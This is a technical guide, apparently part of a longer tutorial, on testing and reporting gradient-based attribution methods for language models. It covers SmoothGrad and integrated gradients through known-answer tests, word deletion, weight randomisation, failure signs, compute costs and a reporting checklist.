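It helps to run these checks on individual texts as well as on averages, because Bansal and colleagues found that the average accuracy of explanations over a dataset hid how much single explanations changed with the settings. SmoothGrad maps could also look stable while their values changed. Going from 50 to 800 samples changed the pixel values over five times as much on an ordinary classifier as on one trained to resist small changes to its input.

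### 6. Test on cases with known answers

The sentences that Ding and Koehn released for their agreement tests are convenient test cases. Their replacement last layers fit only their own models, but on a new model the contrast between two verb forms can serve as the target. For scores based on norms, planted shortcuts are a fairer test. If the model follows instructions, one can run a simple version by putting an invented fact, such as a door code, in the prompt and asking for it. If changing the code changes the answer, the model used the code, and a good score should rank it near the top.

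A few hundred cases are enough to detect a large benefit. For example, if SmoothGrad passes 30 of 200 cases that the vanilla gradient fails, and fails 12 that the vanilla gradient passes, it is ahead by 18 cases, or 9 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about √42/200, or 3.2 points, so the gain is probably real. The comparison should also include random scores as a control.

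### 7. Substitute words without changing the meaning

One test is to replace words in ways that shouldn't affect the model's reasoning, then correlate the scores before and after, using only pairs with the same prediction. The correlation between two runs on the same text with different noise is the highest the method could reach.

This test also needs cases in which the scores should change. If "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The monk bought the daughter a gift because", and the target is still "she" against "he", the first noun should switch from supporting "she" to opposing it, and the second should do the reverse. If the scores stay the same, the method isn't tracking gender. These cases matter because smoothing can create agreement where there should be little. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, more SmoothGrad samples made the maps for one image classifier up to 1.4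 times as similar to the vanilla gradients of a different classifier.

### 8. Delete the top-ranked words

One test is to remove the highest-scoring 10 per cent of words, measure how far the target's log-probability falls, and compare this with the effect of removing random words. With a signed score, a second test is to remove the most negative words, which should raise the log-probability.

The fall could also come from an odd input rather than missing evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing words and found that some produced stranger inputs than others. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs replace tokens with a baseline token to keep the text the same length. A simple precaution is to use two different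 replacements and trust only the results that hold for both.

Retraining the model on texts with the words removed also addresses the problem, but it takes a lot of compute and tests a different model. When Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, they instead masked words in half of each training batch, at random rates between 0 and 100 per cent, and left the other half intact. This didn't reduce accuracy on unmasked texts in their 16 datasets. Without the masking, the models did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. Madsen and colleagues left models such as GPT to future work.

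Erasure, which masks one word at a time, belongs in the same comparison. On short film reviews, it scored 171.3 on the scale that Madsen and colleagues used, against 105.6 for signed integrated gradients. The test favours erasure because the test also masks words, but anyone who mainly wants to know what deleting words would do can measure that directly.

Some tests delete words only partly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) sets a random share of each embedding's entries to zero, with the share depending on the word's score. Such a test is a poor way to compare smoothed and unsmoothed scores, because noise tends to spread the scores more evenly. If one method gives the top word 1 and nine others 0, the test deletes 10 per cent of the entries. If another method gives the same top word 1 and the others 0.9, it deletes 91 per cent. *Faithfulness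 Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such differences can make comparisons unfair, and corrects for the expected loss of information. Deleting the same number of whole words for every method also avoids the problem.

### 9. Randomise the model's weights

One test is to replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and compute the attribution scores again. If the scores hardly change, they depend little on what the model learned.

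Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran this test on BERT in 2021, with ten randomisations per layer. The median cosine similarity and median rank correlation between the integrated gradients scores before and after randomisation were both close to zero, although the rank correlation varied more than it did for images. Training the model on shuffled labels also visibly changed the scores. These results are for integrated gradients, so SmoothGrad needs its own test.

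In the same study, two common quality measures, infidelity and sensitivity, stayed low or even fell as Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT. Good (low) values on these measures therefore don't show that attribution scores reflect what a model has learned.

Results from Zafar and colleagues on text classifiers suggest that norms may change less than signed scores in this test. Rank correlation is a better measure for norms than cosine similarity, because unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine, about 0.75 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a clear failure on an image classifier, where one method's scores still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised.

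A randomisation test of SmoothGrad should also compare two runs on the trained model with different random seeds. If those runs disagree, a low correlation after randomisation doesn't show that the scores depend on the trained weights. Purely random scores would pass the randomisation test, which is why Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient.

SmoothGrad is worth using if it beats the vanilla gradient on tests with known answers and on deletion tests by more than the margin of error, without making the scores less consistent. Integrated gradients has to meet the same standard.

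### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change with the random seed | Too few copies, or a few extreme gradients dominate the average | More copies, or less noise |
| Scores are nearly flat at high σ | The noise has overwhelmed the words | A lower σ |
| A signed score does worse than chance | The gradient has the wrong sign, or normalisation cancels most of the score | SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, or normalisation held constant in the backward pass |
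| The path sum misses the change in output | Too few steps, or a mistake in the set-up | More steps, then a check of the code |

When a signed score does worse than chance, reversing every sign would improve the result on the test cases. But it wouldn't explain the error, and the reversed scores could be wrong on other texts.

When the attributions summed along the path don't equal the change in output, there are only a few possible causes. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth model and a straight path, the gap equals the error in the numerical integral, so using more steps should close it. If it doesn't, dropout may still be on, or the code may be changing position embeddings along the path but leaving their contribution out of the sum.

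The scores can closely match the output change when summed, even if the baseline is flawed. Achara and colleagues used other exam questions as baselines and cut or padded them to the length of the input. The model can respond differently to a question altered in this way, so the scores can add up correctly to a difference other than the intended one. Achara and colleagues also found that the ranking can be stable while the values are inaccurate. Anyone who reports the size of the scores, and not just their order, needs to check both that the ranking is stable and that the values are accurate.

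### What it costs

The table shows how many forward and backward passes the settings above need, and how long they would take at the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured. Long texts would take longer. Explaining a 500-token answer token by token takes 500 times as many passes as explaining one token.

| Method | Passes, one token | Passes, 500 tokens | Time, separate passes | Time, shared forward passes |
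|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 500 | 48 seconds | 14 seconds |
| SmoothGrad | 30 | 15,000 | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 50,000 | 80 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Both combined | 3,000 | 1,500,000 | 40 hours | 11 hours |

The last column uses a shortcut for models that process text from left to right. One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probabilities of all 500 tokens, so each noisy copy needs one forward pass and 500 backward passes. The program must keep the intermediate results in memory until the last backward pass.

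The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of path steps. At 500 steps, integrated gradients would need 250,000 passes for the whole answer. Processing steps in batches saves time, but more steps still take longer. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), going from 10 to 100 steps on a RoBERTa news classifier raised the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

Erasure can take less compute than SmoothGrad for a long answer. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a program can blank one prompt token at a time and measure the change in all 500 answer tokens with one forward pass per blanked token. This takes about 1,000 forward passes, or 69 seconds at the same speeds. Measuring the influence of earlier answer tokens adds about 500 more passes. For a single predicted token, SmoothGrad takes far less compute because it needs 30 passes instead of 1,000.

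Explaining the answer as a whole also reduces computation. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so SmoothGrad needs only 30 passes to score the prompt. The result doesn't show which part of the answer each prompt word affected.

Testing a new model takes little compute by comparison. Six noise levels with 30 copies each, 100 path steps and one vanilla gradient add up to 281 passes per prediction. Running 200 predictions takes about an hour and a half, not counting the deletion and randomisation tests.

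### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. They don't present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies each item to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Checklist item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The exact model version, the target word, any alternative word, and whether the output is a logit, probability or log-probability |
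| Features and display | Tokens or whole words, the aggregation scheme, whether averaging came first, and any rescaling or removal of signs |
| Baseline | The baseline for integrated gradients and the tokens that stay fixed |
| Perturbations | σ, the typical embedding length, the number of embedding entries, and where the noise enters |
| Path or sampling design | The shape of the path, the number of steps, and whether the multiplier is the clean or the noisy embedding |
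| Axioms | Whether the reported scores satisfy completeness, which SmoothGrad scores and norms generally don't |
| Approximation and randomness | The number of copies, the seeds, the agreement between halves, and the error in the path sum |
| Sanity checks | The result of randomising the weights or the training labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with the replacement used for deleted words |
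| Known failure modes | Any signs of failure that appeared, and the texts on which they appeared |

The entries can be short. Sarpong and Commey's example for an image classifier covers the path and its accuracy by stating that integrated gradients used 200 steps and came within 1 per cent of a 2,000-step run. The entry for SmoothGrad needs to include the numerical value of σ, because readers can interpret a rule such as Ding and Koehn's in more than one way.
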